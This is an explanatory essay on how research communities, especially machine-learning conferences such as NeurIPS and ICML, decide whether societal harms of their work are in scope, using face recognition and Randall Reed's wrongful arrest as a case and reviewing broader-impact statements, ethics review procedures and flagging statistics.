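# How technical communities decide whether the societal impacts of their work are in scope

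## What does it mean for a societal impact to be in scope?

A societal impact is *in scope* for a technical community when the community treats it as something its members must consider, discuss or act on as part of their technical work. Some uses of methods, standards and software do harm, and each community decides for itself whether the people who made them must consider that harm. Some conferences require authors to write about it. Some standards bodies offer advice that designers may ignore. Under the Open Source Definition, developers can't restrict the purposes for which people use their code.

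### One arrest and the people behind it

On the day after Thanksgiving, police pulled over Randall Reed, an Atlanta man, and arrested him on a Louisiana warrant for larceny. Reed had never been to Louisiana. Investigators there had taken a surveillance still of men buying designer purses with a stolen credit card and run it through Clearview AI, an app that searches for a face among billions of photographs from the internet. The app identified Reed. He spent a week in jail, and the case collapsed only after his lawyer had looked at a shop's footage and Reed had sent the police photographs and a video of his own face. Kashmir Hill, a technology reporter at The New York Times, told the story in the Fresh Air radio episode *Exposing the secretive company at the forefront of facial recognition technology*. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports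 over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years.

Clearview's founder, Hoan Ton-That, had previously made Facebook apps and iPhone quizzes. He could build a search engine for faces because other people had already solved the hard parts and put their solutions online. Hill interviewed many of the researchers who had worked on facial recognition over the decades. In a talk at the University of Virginia's law school, she said that everyone in the chain had assumed someone else would deal with the consequences for society.

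Whatever code Clearview started from, a program called OpenFace shows how a method reaches strangers. In 2015 three Google researchers published FaceNet, a technique for recognizing faces. By October, The Next Web (2015) reported, a team at Carnegie Mellon University had turned it into free software that could recognize a person in real time from ten reference photos. Brandon Amos, who wrote the program, stated on its page that the developers "do not support" applications that violate privacy and security, and that they aimed to help cognitively impaired people.

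An organisation can treat a societal impact as in scope for one decision and not for another. Google had discussed a tool like Clearview's as early as 2011, and its then chairman, Eric Schmidt, called it the one technology Google had built and decided to hold back, for fear of what a dictator might do with it. Google's managers therefore considered the effects of face search when deciding about a product, but those concerns evidently did not stop its researchers from publishing a face recognition method four years later.

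Courts have begun to address whether the last person in this line, the police officer, must consider how face recognition is used. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a suit against a detective accused of relying on a face-recognition match alone. The judge held that the Constitution forbids an arrest on that basis. The plaintiff also alleges that the detective's own department allowed officers to treat a match only as a lead. If that is true, the detective disregarded a written rule about deployment. People earlier in the line have such a rule only if a legislature, an employer or their own technical community gives them one.

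### Harm in the research and harm from its use

Reed suffered a *downstream harm*, which arises when other people use, deploy or build on technical work. A *research-process harm* comes from doing the research itself, and face recognition provides an example of this too. Developers had long trained their systems mostly on photographs of white men, and the systems made more mistakes on everyone else. To get a better mix, Google hired a contractor to collect pictures of Black people, and the contractor targeted homeless people and students, Hill told Fresh Air.

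A community can fairly easily write a rule against the contractor's conduct. The researchers, or people they paid, collected the photographs before anyone reviewed the work, so a reviewer can ask how they did it without having to predict anything. The remedy is also obvious, which is to ask the subjects properly or leave them alone. To prevent Reed's arrest, by contrast, a conference would have had to hold the researchers who developed some earlier method responsible for choices that a start-up and a Louisiana detective made years later.

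The computing community already punishes misconduct in the research process. *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021) points out that a researcher who plagiarizes has trouble getting or keeping a job, and argues that the same should be true of one who keeps choosing antisocial projects, even if the work is rigorous. Most communities have found it much harder to penalize researchers for the projects they choose.

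The distinction does not always match what protects people. Google's contractor was collecting face data so that the systems would make fewer errors on people like Reed. A rule that covered only data collection would have stopped the contractor, and the false matches would have continued unless the company then found willing subjects.

### Kinds of rule, and four questions to ask of them

A community that notices a possible harm has roughly five options. The table applies each to an imaginary paper on face recognition.

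| Kind of rule | What it means for the authors |
|---|---|
| Silence | They report the method's accuracy and stop there. |
| Encouragement | Guidance invites them to discuss surveillance, and they may decline. |
| Mandatory disclosure | They must write about likely harms, whatever they conclude. |
| Review | Someone else examines the paper on ethical grounds and can ask for changes. |
| Prohibition | The community refuses the work, or forbids certain uses of it. |

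Communities combine disclosure, review and prohibition. A conference can require disclosure from everyone, review a few papers and prohibit almost nothing. A community can even rule out a way of preventing downstream harm, which goes further than staying silent about it. The open-source definition, for example, doesn't let developers put use restrictions in their licences.

A rule's label reveals little about its force, so it helps to ask the same questions about each rule: which harms it covers, whose acts it governs, who decides whether someone has complied, and what happens to a person who ignores it. These questions are close to the parameters that *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) draws from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who describes accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum that can question, judge and perhaps punish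 the actor.

Hecht and colleagues proposed that peer reviewers insist that papers and grant proposals consider "all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative". As a first test of what is reasonable, they suggested press coverage: if a relevant harm has received significant media attention, authors should address it. Reviewers would decide whether authors had met this requirement. Hecht and colleagues treated net harm differently for grants and papers. They argued that grant reviewers should be very critical of a project that would do net harm, because nobody is entitled to public money for it, but that conferences should publish even papers that reviewers and authors agree will do more harm than good. For papers, the proposal therefore requires only disclosure, and the penalty for choosing a harmful project falls on the researcher's career.

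Amos's sentence about OpenFace is weaker on the same questions. It names a harm and is addressed to users, but it gives nobody the job of deciding and sets no penalty beyond withholding the developers' support.

### Why a community might keep its scope narrow

The most common defence is a division of labour, in which researchers work out what is possible, and companies, legislators and courts decide what is allowed. Hill connects this habit with Robert Oppenheimer's remark about the atomic bomb that when something is "technically sweet" you go ahead, and argue about what to do with it only after the technical success. The arrangement sometimes works. American law restrained wiretaps and bugs, which is why most surveillance cameras in the country record no sound. The Markup's interview *Face Scanning and the Freedom to "Be Stupid In Public"* (2023) describes an Illinois law on biometric data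 that keeps the owner of Madison Square Garden from using face recognition at its Chicago theatre, although it has used the technology in New York to turn away lawyers whose firms are suing it. But a division of labour protects people only if somebody acts to set the limits. The same interview reports that six months before Hill exposed Clearview, the company demonstrated its app to a group of state attorneys general, who found it creepy, but none of them opened an investigation.

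Another difficulty is expertise, since a specialist in computer vision has no training in policing or labour economics. Hecht and colleagues more or less accept this, and answer that authors should read social scientists, who know a good deal about the effects of interventions and the limits of what anyone can know about them. That is a fair answer for authors, but it helps less with review, because the people who judge the passage on social effects at a technical conference mostly share the authors' training.

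Authors also object that they cannot foresee every use of what they make. Hecht and colleagues reply that researchers already predict benefits whenever they justify a paper or grant proposal, so they can make an honest attempt to predict harms too. This reply works well for most applied work but is weaker for a theorem whose author promises no benefits.

A fourth argument is that tools are neutral and that responsibility belongs to whoever uses them. A technology has *dual use* when it serves both beneficial and harmful purposes. For example, the Clearview app that helped to jail Reed also led a Homeland Security officer to a man who was sexually abusing a child.

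Finally, researchers appeal to freedom of inquiry. In the late 1970s, farmworkers and others in California sued their state university for spending public money on machines, such as a mechanical tomato harvester, that they said benefited a few private interests. The university answered that accepting the charge "would require elimination of all research with any potential practical application" (Winner, 1980, *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*). Freedom of inquiry is a serious argument against prohibiting research but only a weak one against reviewing it, because having to write three paragraphs about likely harms hardly seems to limit what an author can study.

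### Why a community might widen it

*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte et al., 2026) cites earlier work that distinguishes intended effects from foreseeable ones and holds researchers responsible for effects they could foresee. Nobody intended Reed's arrest, but Google and Facebook had each built a face-search tool and withheld it as too dangerous, which is good evidence that competent engineers could foresee harm. Their restraint did not stop Clearview, whose breakthrough, Hill told The Markup, was ethical rather than technological: the company did what others had been unwilling to do. If engineers' restraint only leaves the market to less scrupulous people, engineers have a reason to want rules that also bind the less scrupulous, though no conference could have bound Clearview.

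The political theorist Langdon Winner argues against the idea that tools are neutral. He uses "politics" to mean arrangements of power and authority among people, and claims that a design can settle some of these before anyone uses it. His famous example is Robert Moses, who built New York's parkways and specified overpasses on Long Island with as little as nine feet of clearance. Buses were twelve feet tall, so poor and Black New Yorkers, who normally relied on public transit, had a harder time reaching the public park at Jones Beach. Winner's account of Moses's motives comes from Robert Caro's biography, so the example depends on Caro's evidence.

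The tomato harvester is a better example because its effects did not depend on anyone intending harm. Each machine cost more than $50,000, which suited only very large farms, and it cut the cost of harvesting by five to seven dollars a ton. Between the early 1960s and 1973, the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 to about 600, and by the late 1970s about 32,000 jobs had been lost. Two researchers who studied the controversy concluded that the machine's developers had not intended to concentrate the industry, but the design still favoured large growers. Similarly, training facial recognition systems mostly on images of white men made false matches more likely for other people before any detective ran a search.

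Winner also considers a stronger thesis, that some technologies require a particular political order however they are designed. Friedrich Engels, for example, thought cotton mills and railways required authority. If a technology does require such an order, changing its design achieves little, and the main decision is whether to build it at all.

None of this shows that the designers are the right people to weigh the effects. One can accept everything Winner reports about tomatoes and still think the legislature should have dealt with those effects. Winner adds that people have the most freedom to choose when a technique is new, and soon lose that freedom through investment and habit. If so, waiting for the legislature leaves less freedom to choose. Conference review may also come too late. Nishi and colleagues observe that by the time reviewers see a paper, its authors have usually chosen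 the problem, collected the data and run most of the experiments.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum supplied the third argument in 1996, and Cooper and colleagues, Nissenbaum among them, have since restated it for machine learning. It begins from an account of blame by Joel Feinberg, on which people are to blame for a harm when they caused it and were at fault in doing so. Nissenbaum saw four features of computing that keep anyone from stepping forward:

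- *Many hands* hide the cause. Firms, teams, borrowed modules and hardware all contribute to a system, and the person nearest the accident is often not the one who made the decisions.
- Talk of *"bugs"* hides the fault, since everyone expects software to have them.
- The *computer as scapegoat* draws blame away from people and onto a machine that cannot bear it.
- *Ownership without liability* lets a software company keep the rights to a product while its terms of service disclaim the damage.

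Machine learning makes at least two of these worse. Developers now reuse whole trained models as they once reused code, so a system can contain components that are themselves the work of many hands. Machine learning also makes errors easier to excuse. If a skin-cancer classifier is advertised as 94 percent accurate, its makers can describe each wrong diagnosis as one of the expected six in a hundred. Developers could excuse Reed's false match in the same way.

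The problem of many hands also provides the best argument for the narrow view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, it makes no sense to blame people for an accident they could not have avoided by acting differently. A researcher who wrote one face-recognition paper among hundreds can sincerely say that Reed would have gone to jail anyway. But everyone else in the chain can say the same, and then nobody answers for his week in jail. Cooper and colleagues consider such harms difficult but feasible to trace, though tracing starts only after the damage is done. A community that wants someone to think about deployment beforehand has to assign that job, and its power to do so depends on what it controls.

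### Who controls what

At machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICLR, volunteer reviewers assess papers and program chairs make the final decisions. Computer-security conferences select papers in much the same way, but their researchers often study attacks on systems currently in use. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open body that writes the internet's main technical standards, admits a proposal when a working group reaches "rough consensus" on it and a steering group approves the text. Professional societies such as the Association for Computing Machinery admit people rather than work, and ask them to follow a code of ethics. In open-source projects, maintainers decide which code to merge, but anyone whose contribution they refuse can copy the project and continue it without them.

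## What do machine-learning conferences ask of authors?

Machine-learning researchers depend on conference papers for jobs and promotion, so the people who select the papers can ask a lot of authors. In 2020, the organizers of the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the field's largest meetings, began requiring authors to discuss how their work might affect society.

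### From a proposal to a requirement

Hecht and colleagues first published their proposal in March 2018, as a post for the Association for Computing Machinery's Future of Computing Academy. Authors would add a section on harms near the end of the paper, support the harms they named with citations, and propose laws or technologies that might reduce them. For example, the inventor of a new system for assigning small tasks to online workers would acknowledge that such work often pays very little, and might argue for extending minimum-wage laws to it. Any reviewer could apply the proposal without waiting for a committee to adopt it, and cite the post as justification. Hecht and colleagues discouraged boilerplate but expected some authors to use it, and thought even that would improve on papers that almost never mentioned harm.

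NeurIPS took up the idea for its 2020 meeting. Its *Call For Papers* (2020) required every author to include a statement of the work's potential broader impact, covering both positive and negative outcomes, "in order to provide a balanced perspective". When the organizers announced the rule, they added that the field's growing influence obliged researchers to think about "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure" as well as useful products. The statement did not count toward the page limit. In its answers to authors' questions, NeurIPS (2020) recommended Hecht and colleagues' post as guidance and allowed authors to write that the discussion was not applicable if their work was very theoretical.

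The NeurIPS chairs changed the proposal in two ways. Hecht and colleagues wanted reviewers to insist on a rigorous discussion, but NeurIPS reviewers only recorded whether they found the discussion adequate, and NeurIPS promised not to reject a paper solely because of that section. The chairs also kept the power to refuse a paper that everyone expected to do more harm than good, which Hecht and colleagues would have published.

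### Could NeurIPS reject a paper on ethical grounds in 2020?

The 2020 rules allowed papers to be rejected on ethical grounds, although accounts conflict on this. The call for papers, signed by the four program chairs and the general chair, warned that a submission "may be rejected for ethical considerations" whatever its scientific quality. Its examples were work that introduces or worsens unfair bias through its methods, data or uses, and work meant mainly to hurt people. The confusion probably comes from the promise that a good paper would not be rejected for a careless impact statement. The two rules are compatible, since a paper could still be rejected for other reasons, such as objectionable data.

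Under NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020), reviewers answered one question about the impact statement and another about whether the submission raised ethical concerns, and kept their scores independent of their answer about ethics. If a reviewer raised a concern and the area chair, who supervises the reviewers of a group of papers, agreed, specialists in ethics and machine learning also read the paper. VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020) quotes the computer scientist Michael Littman as saying that final acceptance of these papers depended on a positive assessment from the specialists.

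Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, summarize the chairs' later analysis of the review process. The chairs sent 13 flagged papers to ethics specialists, then rejected four and accepted seven on the condition that their authors revise the impact section or remove problematic datasets. All 13 had strong technical reviews, so ethics very likely decided the four rejections. The rejection rate was high, but the chairs had forwarded only flagged papers with a good chance of acceptance.

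Many participants remained unsure of the rule. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports that two years later people were still asking whether an ethical problem alone could justify rejecting a technically sound paper. They asked on OpenReview, the website where NeurIPS reviewers now discuss submissions.

### Benefits and risks that observers foresaw

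Prunkl and colleagues compared the NeurIPS requirement with two older arrangements. Institutional review boards, which approve research on human subjects, examine a project before it starts but look mainly at direct effects on the subjects. Funding bodies such as the US National Science Foundation also ask about a project at the start and consider a broad range of consequences, but their wording encourages applicants to dwell on benefits. The NeurIPS requirement applied to nearly all research and covered future uses, including harms as well as benefits. Its weakness was that, like all conference review, it came after the research was done.

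Prunkl and colleagues hoped for benefits of four kinds:

- *Anticipation.* Researchers know the technical limits of their methods and can warn of some problems before lawmakers would notice them.
- *Action.* Other researchers, companies and policymakers can respond to a warning while there is still time to prevent the harm.
- *Reflection.* Authors who have to think about consequences may choose different projects later.
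- *Coordination.* A large collection of statements would show where researchers agree about a risk and where they do not.

They also listed ways the requirement could fail. Statements might be uninformative or biased, and readers might be falsely reassured by a statement that left out a risk. Researchers might resent the task and come to dislike responsible research. The community might split along political lines. People might also conclude from the rule that individual researchers are the best judges of their own work, or that ethics is a formality to complete once the science is done. They also worried that authors lacked the expertise to write the statements. They pointed out that few people would ask an ethicist to append a statement on whether a definition of fairness is computationally feasible, and that a few paragraphs of social forecasting by a computer scientist might trivialize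 the subject.

A British experiment supports the pessimistic view. A research council asked nanoscientists applying for grants to list any environmental, health, societal or ethical risks of their projects. Very few mentioned environmental effects, none mentioned future effects on society, and most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety. In interviews, applicants complained that they had no guidance and felt "out of their depth". The applicants who dealt with larger effects had brought in specialists from other disciplines. This was one small trial in another field, but NeurIPS authors had less help than the nanoscientists needed, and they also faced a deadline. Prunkl and colleagues pointed out that authors short of time would work on the paper rather than on a statement that hardly affected its chances of acceptance.

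Their remedies included clearer aims, guidance for authors and reviewers, outside experts and prizes for good statements. They warned that overly detailed guidance tends to produce boilerplate.

### The checklist and the code

In 2021 NeurIPS dropped the separate impact statement. *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) explains that authors had wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how they wrote about it. The new program chairs therefore combined the impact statement with an existing reproducibility checklist and put the result in the paper template, hoping that authors would see the questions early. Most questions were about transparency, such as whether the authors had described the limitations of their work. Authors could answer yes, no or "n/a", and the chairs told reviewers to reward candour about harms rather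 than punish it.

The new rule also let authors put a discussion of societal impacts anywhere in the paper, but the discussion now counted towards the page limit. The chairs raised the limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to give priority to societal impacts in the extra space. But authors could use the ninth page for another experiment instead, which reviewers of a technical paper might well value more.

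During the 2020 trial, NeurIPS had no public guidelines on which practices or outcomes would count as ethically relevant, so authors had to guess. A committee of machine-learning researchers, AI ethicists and legal scholars then wrote some. Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines*, explain that one part dealt with research's possible negative effects on society and the other with research practice, such as consent and personal information in datasets. They cite requests for more structure, including one from Prunkl and colleagues, as a reason for writing the guidelines.

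A provisional Code of Ethics followed in 2022 to give authors fuller guidance and clearer expectations. The organizers published the full code in 2023, and the ethics review chairs of NeurIPS (2023) said this formally codified a foundation for ethics at the conference. Reviewers could now flag a paper for breaching the code itself, and they flagged 53 main-track papers for this that year.

### The rules in 2026

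NeurIPS still requires the checklist but not a section on broader impacts. In its handbook for authors and reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) says that authors should consider the potential negative effects of their work and may discuss them anywhere in the paper, within nine pages. Answering "no" to a checklist question is typically not grounds for rejection.

The Code of Ethics is stricter about harm caused during the research than about downstream harm. Authors must pay crowdworkers at least the local minimum wage and follow their institution's procedures for research on people. If they build a dataset from real people's data, they should obtain explicit consent or explain why they could not. For downstream harm, authors mostly need only consider whether someone could use the technology to injure people, discriminate in healthcare or credit, commit fraud or spread propaganda, and whether the research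 will damage the environment.

NeurIPS does restrict some work, however. It refuses research "whose primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems", prohibits circulating work that builds on or facilitates illegal activity, and strongly discourages work that could be used to deny people rights such as privacy, speech or liberty. Anyone can report a violation to a hotline, and the organizers may investigate even after publication. They can withdraw a paper's published status, inform the authors' institutions and bar people from future meetings.

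NeurIPS's ban on weapons research depends on the authors' aim. A researcher who sets out to make a missile deadlier breaks the rule, but one who improves a tracking method that a missile designer could obviously use only has to consider the danger.

ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, kept the separate statement. Its 2026 call for papers requires a section on broader impact, including ethical aspects and future societal consequences, at the end of the paper and outside the page limit. If the consequences are those "well established when advancing the field of machine learning", authors may use a ready-made text verbatim. That text includes the statement that the work has many potential societal consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICML thus provides the kind of boilerplate that Hecht and colleagues had expected authors to produce.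 It does encourage authors to consider whether they have more to say, since the ethics reviewers will see the statement if someone flags the paper.

ICML requires an impact statement for a paper that, for example, makes face recognition slightly more accurate. It exempts position papers, which argue for a view about what the field should do, such as banning face recognition, because it expects the paper itself to explain the impact.

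The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) requires authors to follow a code of ethics, but the ethics statement is optional. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), whose conferences cover language technology, requires authors to complete a responsible research checklist covering risks, data and human participants. Since its EMNLP conference in 2025, it has published the answers with the papers, so readers as well as reviewers can check them. This gives authors a reason to answer carefully, because a colleague who knows the dataset can notice a false answer years later.

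### What happens to a flagged paper

At NeurIPS in 2026, a paper with a possible ethical problem goes through these steps.

1. **A reviewer or area chair raises the concern.** The review form has boxes for eight kinds of major concern, among them human subjects, consent, discrimination, safety and human rights, which includes surveillance. Ticking one asks for ethics review. A reviewer who is already sure of the problem ticks a different box, explains the problem in the review and leaves the specialists out of it.
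2. **Ethics reviewers read the paper.** They take up to five papers each, compare the work with the Code of Ethics and recommend ways to reduce the risks. For 2026 the main period ran from July 6 to 20, with emergency reviews until August 13.
3. **The authors reply.** They see the ethics reviews without the reviewers' names. NeurIPS does not publicly label the paper as flagged.
4. **The ordinary reviewers and the area chair weigh the comments.** They treat the ethics reviews as advice, together with the technical reviews and the authors' reply.
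5. **The chairs decide.** Ethics reviewers cannot reject anything. In extreme cases the program chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds, regardless of its scientific quality.

The NeurIPS ethics review chairs (2026) write in their call for ethics reviewers that rejection on ethical grounds is a rare response to gross violations of the code of ethics, and that in past cases the authors received substantial guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit. ICML divides the powers in the same way. Its ethics committee comments on papers, and its program chairs can reject them in extreme cases.

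Ordinary reviewers have more power over ethics than this division suggests. In 2020 they kept ethical concerns out of their scores. In 2026 a NeurIPS paper should have no unaddressed ethical considerations to earn either of the top two scores, and unaddressed considerations can justify the lowest. NeurIPS gives failure to discuss dual use as an example of a clear concern that needs no specialist. Under the handbook, those handling the paper decide whether to request a revision or reject it with encouragement to submit elsewhere, as with any other fixable flaw. A paper can therefore be rejected over a missing discussion of harm without a program chair formally rejecting it on ethical grounds, and nobody counts such cases.

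### How many papers reviewers flag

The table gives the published figures for NeurIPS. The 2022 to 2024 figures include the datasets and benchmarks track, where ethical problems are more common. The submission counts for the other years cover only the main track.

| Year | Submissions | Flagged | Share | Ethics reviewers | Published outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | over 9,400 | not published; 13 reached ethics specialists | – | – | 4 rejected, 7 accepted on conditions |
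| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 | 2.9% | 105 | 1 rejected, 8 accepted on conditions |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 | 4.4% | 128 | ethics chairs recommended rejection or conditions for 4 dataset papers |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | 3.8% | 396 | – |
| 2024 | 17,491 | 958 | 5.5% | 377 | – |
| 2025 | 21,575 | – | – | 641 | – |

The number of flags in 2022 is uncertain. Luccioni and colleagues, who chaired the ethics review that year, reported 419 in the main track and 81 in the datasets track, or 500 in total. The figure of 474 comes from the following year's NeurIPS chairs, who called their statistics preliminary. The NeurIPS (2024) fact sheet gives the 2024 count, but the NeurIPS (2025) fact sheet lists only submissions and ethics reviewers, not flags.

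The 2023 chairs took the lower share of flagged papers as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. That was optimistic, and the share rose to its highest recorded level the next year. A flag count depends on reviewers' habits as much as on authors' conduct. In the main track, flags for discrimination and bias rose from 47 in 2022 to 122 in 2023, but 2023 was also the first year reviewers had to name at least one area of concern. In 2022, they had left the area blank on 80 flagged papers and chosen "I don't know" on 38.

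The best evidence on how reviewers flag papers for ethics review comes from 2021, when the NeurIPS organizers gave 882 papers to two independent committees each. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that one set of committees flagged 23 of these papers and the other flagged 22, but they agreed on only three. That is more than the roughly 0.6 papers expected by chance, but whether a paper got an ethics review still depended largely on who read it. Some reviewers flagged papers simply because the authors had presented their results badly.

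Ethics reviewers agreed with each other more often. Of the papers with two ethics reviews, both reviewers saw a problem in about 39 percent, neither did in 35 percent, and they disagreed on the other 26 percent.

Reviewers also missed some papers. Late in the 2021 process, the program chairs searched the submissions for keywords and found unflagged work on surveillance, on generating faces and voices, and on datasets that their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons. The chairs searched again in 2022 for terms such as "facial recognition". Searching every submission this way takes little effort, and Bengio and colleagues recommended that future organizers do it systematically and early.

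Papers flagged for ethics review are seldom rejected on ethical grounds. Bengio and colleagues called the reviews "educational, not prohibitive", and unlike their predecessors they sent every flagged paper to ethics reviewers, including those with no hope of acceptance. Ethics reviewers usually asked authors to add a discussion, and sometimes to use a different dataset or run further experiments. The chairs accepted eight papers on conditions, and all eight eventually appeared. They rejected a ninth because they judged that its authors could not make the necessary changes before the final deadline. Overall, 16 percent of flagged papers were accepted, compared with 25.6 percent of all submissions, but this gap is weak evidence that ethical concerns reduced a paper's chances, since reviewers sometimes flagged papers they already disliked.

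The datasets track had more serious cases. Of the 81 papers flagged there in 2022, Luccioni and colleagues confirmed ethical problems in 31, and considered 25 of those serious and four severe. Most of the concerns were about how the authors had obtained and handled people's data, and such problems are easier to confirm than predictions about future use.

ACL's reviewers also flag many more papers than its ethics committee selects for full review. In ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024), the ethics chairs counted 391 flagged papers and selected 75 for full review. They recorded major issues in 27 papers, minor issues in 24 and no issue in one, and recommended rejecting four. NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021) reports that the program chairs of ACL's North American conference accepted seven papers on conditions, and mostly wanted authors to clarify matters such as how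 they had treated human subjects.

### Two papers under the rules

Suppose a group of authors proves that a method for training models reaches a good solution in fewer steps than anyone had shown. They have no application in mind. At NeurIPS, they complete the checklist, mark the question about societal impact "n/a" and use all nine pages for mathematics. At ICML, they paste the ready-made impact statement before the references. Reviewers at either conference would have little reason to flag the paper.

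Yet faster training helps everyone who trains models, including people who build face-recognition systems. ICML's exception covers consequences like this, which authors share with the rest of the field. The exception is sensible for a single theorem, because a paragraph about everything that faster training might lead to would be guesswork. But when it is applied to thousands of papers, nobody has to discuss their combined effect, which is again the problem of many hands.

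A second group builds a program that tracks pedestrians between street cameras by their clothing and gait, and trains it on footage of passers-by. NeurIPS asks much more of this group. They should limit the personal information in the footage, and get consent from the people filmed or explain why they could not. If they use someone else's footage, they need to confirm that its creators have not withdrawn it. They should check local law before collecting surveillance data in bulk. They should also consider how a police force or a stalker might use the tracker, and say what they expect in the paper's nine pages. If they release a model with a high risk of misuse, they should add safeguards, such as requiring users to agree to a code of conduct first.

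A reviewer who has doubts can tick the human-rights box to bring in ethics reviewers. If the authors do not mention dual use, the reviewer can treat the omission as a clear fault without consulting the ethics reviewers. But if no reviewer notices a problem and nobody runs a keyword search, the paper gets only the usual review.

At ICML the same authors must write an impact statement. The ready-made text is not meant for them, because following individuals through a city is not a consequence of machine learning in general. They could still use it, and the call for papers sets no penalty for doing so. Their main risk is that a reviewer flags the paper and the ethics committee finds the ready-made text in place of a discussion of surveillance.

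Neither conference bans the tracker. If the authors extended it to guess each pedestrian's race, they would breach the NeurIPS code, under which surveillance should not be used to predict protected characteristics. If they designed it chiefly to make an armed drone deadlier, NeurIPS would refuse the paper. If they presented it as a way to find lost children, they could publish it, and the ban on weapons research would not apply even if an army later used the program in its drones.

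## Do impact statements and ethics flags change research?

A rule about societal impacts can affect authors in at least three ways. Having to write about harm may make them think about it (*reflection*). They may warn readers of a danger (*disclosure*). They may also collect different data, build something else or abandon a project (*redirection*). Most of the evidence concerns disclosure, because anyone can read a published impact statement. Far fewer people have checked whether authors changed the work itself.

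### Papers from before the requirement

Machine-learning authors almost never mentioned harm before conferences asked them to. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) examined the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Ninety-eight did not mention any possible negative effect, one mentioned the possibility in passing, and one discussed it. The 98 included work on identifying people in images, swapping faces and synthesizing video.

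Birhane and colleagues chose famous papers because these reflect and shape what the field values. They read only the abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions, so they would have missed a warning in an appendix. A random sample of whole papers might give a somewhat higher figure than two in a hundred, but the figure would have to be much higher to change the conclusion.

Sixty-eight of the same papers mentioned no societal need that the work might serve, and only four argued rigorously for a connection to one. Most of these influential authors justified their projects by what other machine-learning researchers needed. This weakens Hecht and colleagues' argument, which relies on authors already predicting benefits.

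### What authors wrote in 2020

In 2020 NeurIPS required authors to include an impact statement in their papers. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences, and the shortest consisted of the words "Not applicable".

Ashurst and colleagues found that about 10 percent of the papers opted out in this way. They counted any statement of more than 60 words as a genuine attempt and judged the 361 shorter ones by hand. The opt-out rate was 25 percent for papers on theory, 24 percent for optimization, and 1 percent for the social aspects of machine learning. NeurIPS had told theorists they could skip the discussion, so the three quarters who wrote something anyway deserve credit.

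Impact statements in computer vision, the field that includes face recognition, averaged 166 words. Those in language research averaged 223, excluding the longest statement of all, which OpenAI attached to its paper on the language model GPT-3. That statement ran to 4,337 words and covered misuse, fairness and energy use. Some of the paper's authors had contributed mainly this kind of analysis, and few small university teams could dedicate people to it.

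Authors also wrote more about good effects than bad ones. The average statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative", and only 37 percent of statements contained any synonym of "limitation". Counting synonyms is a crude measure, as Ashurst and colleagues admit. An author who mentions a use in healthcare probably means it as a benefit, even without the word "positive".

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read a sample of 300 of the statements. Bias came up in 24 percent, robustness and reliability in 21 percent, and privacy in 19 percent. Only 10 percent dealt with the environment and 6 percent with labour. These figures provide some of the coordination that Prunkl and colleagues hoped for, since they show which harms the field recognizes and which it neglects.

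The individual statements were less useful. Jessica Hullman, a member of that team, recalls in *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024) that many were "fairly vacuous" and mentioned privacy or fairness without engaging with existing research on either. She partly blames incentives, since authors gain nothing by being frank about the harm their work could do.

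### What happened when the requirement ended

NeurIPS replaced its mandatory impact statement with a checklist in 2021, which gives a rough idea of how many authors would discuss societal impact without being required to. In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) found such a discussion in 768 accepted papers, or 32.9 percent. They searched for phrases such as "societal impact", so they may have missed discussions that used other words, but they read a dozen of the papers without a match and found no discussion in any of them.

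The fall from 90 percent to 33 percent suggests that most authors in 2020 wrote a statement only because NeurIPS required one. Even so, a third of papers is far more than Birhane and colleagues found in earlier years, partly because the checklist still included a question about negative impacts for every author.

The pattern was similar at ISMIR, a smaller conference that is the main meeting on computing and music and gives authors an optional extra page for ethics. Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers*, report that 37 of the 133 papers in 2024 used the page. Six of these statements reported only that a review board had approved the study, and two more did not discuss any implications. The other 29 did, which is 22 percent of all the papers.

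| Papers | Rule at the time | Share that discussed impacts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 highly cited papers, 2008–09 and 2018–19 | none | 2% mentioned any harm |
| NeurIPS 2020, accepted | mandatory statement | 90% wrote one |
| NeurIPS 2021, accepted | checklist, discussion encouraged | 33% |
| ISMIR 2024 | optional extra page | 22% |

The rows measure slightly different things, since a NeurIPS statement could discuss only benefits. But the differences between the rows are large enough to show that authors write about impacts mostly when a conference requires it.

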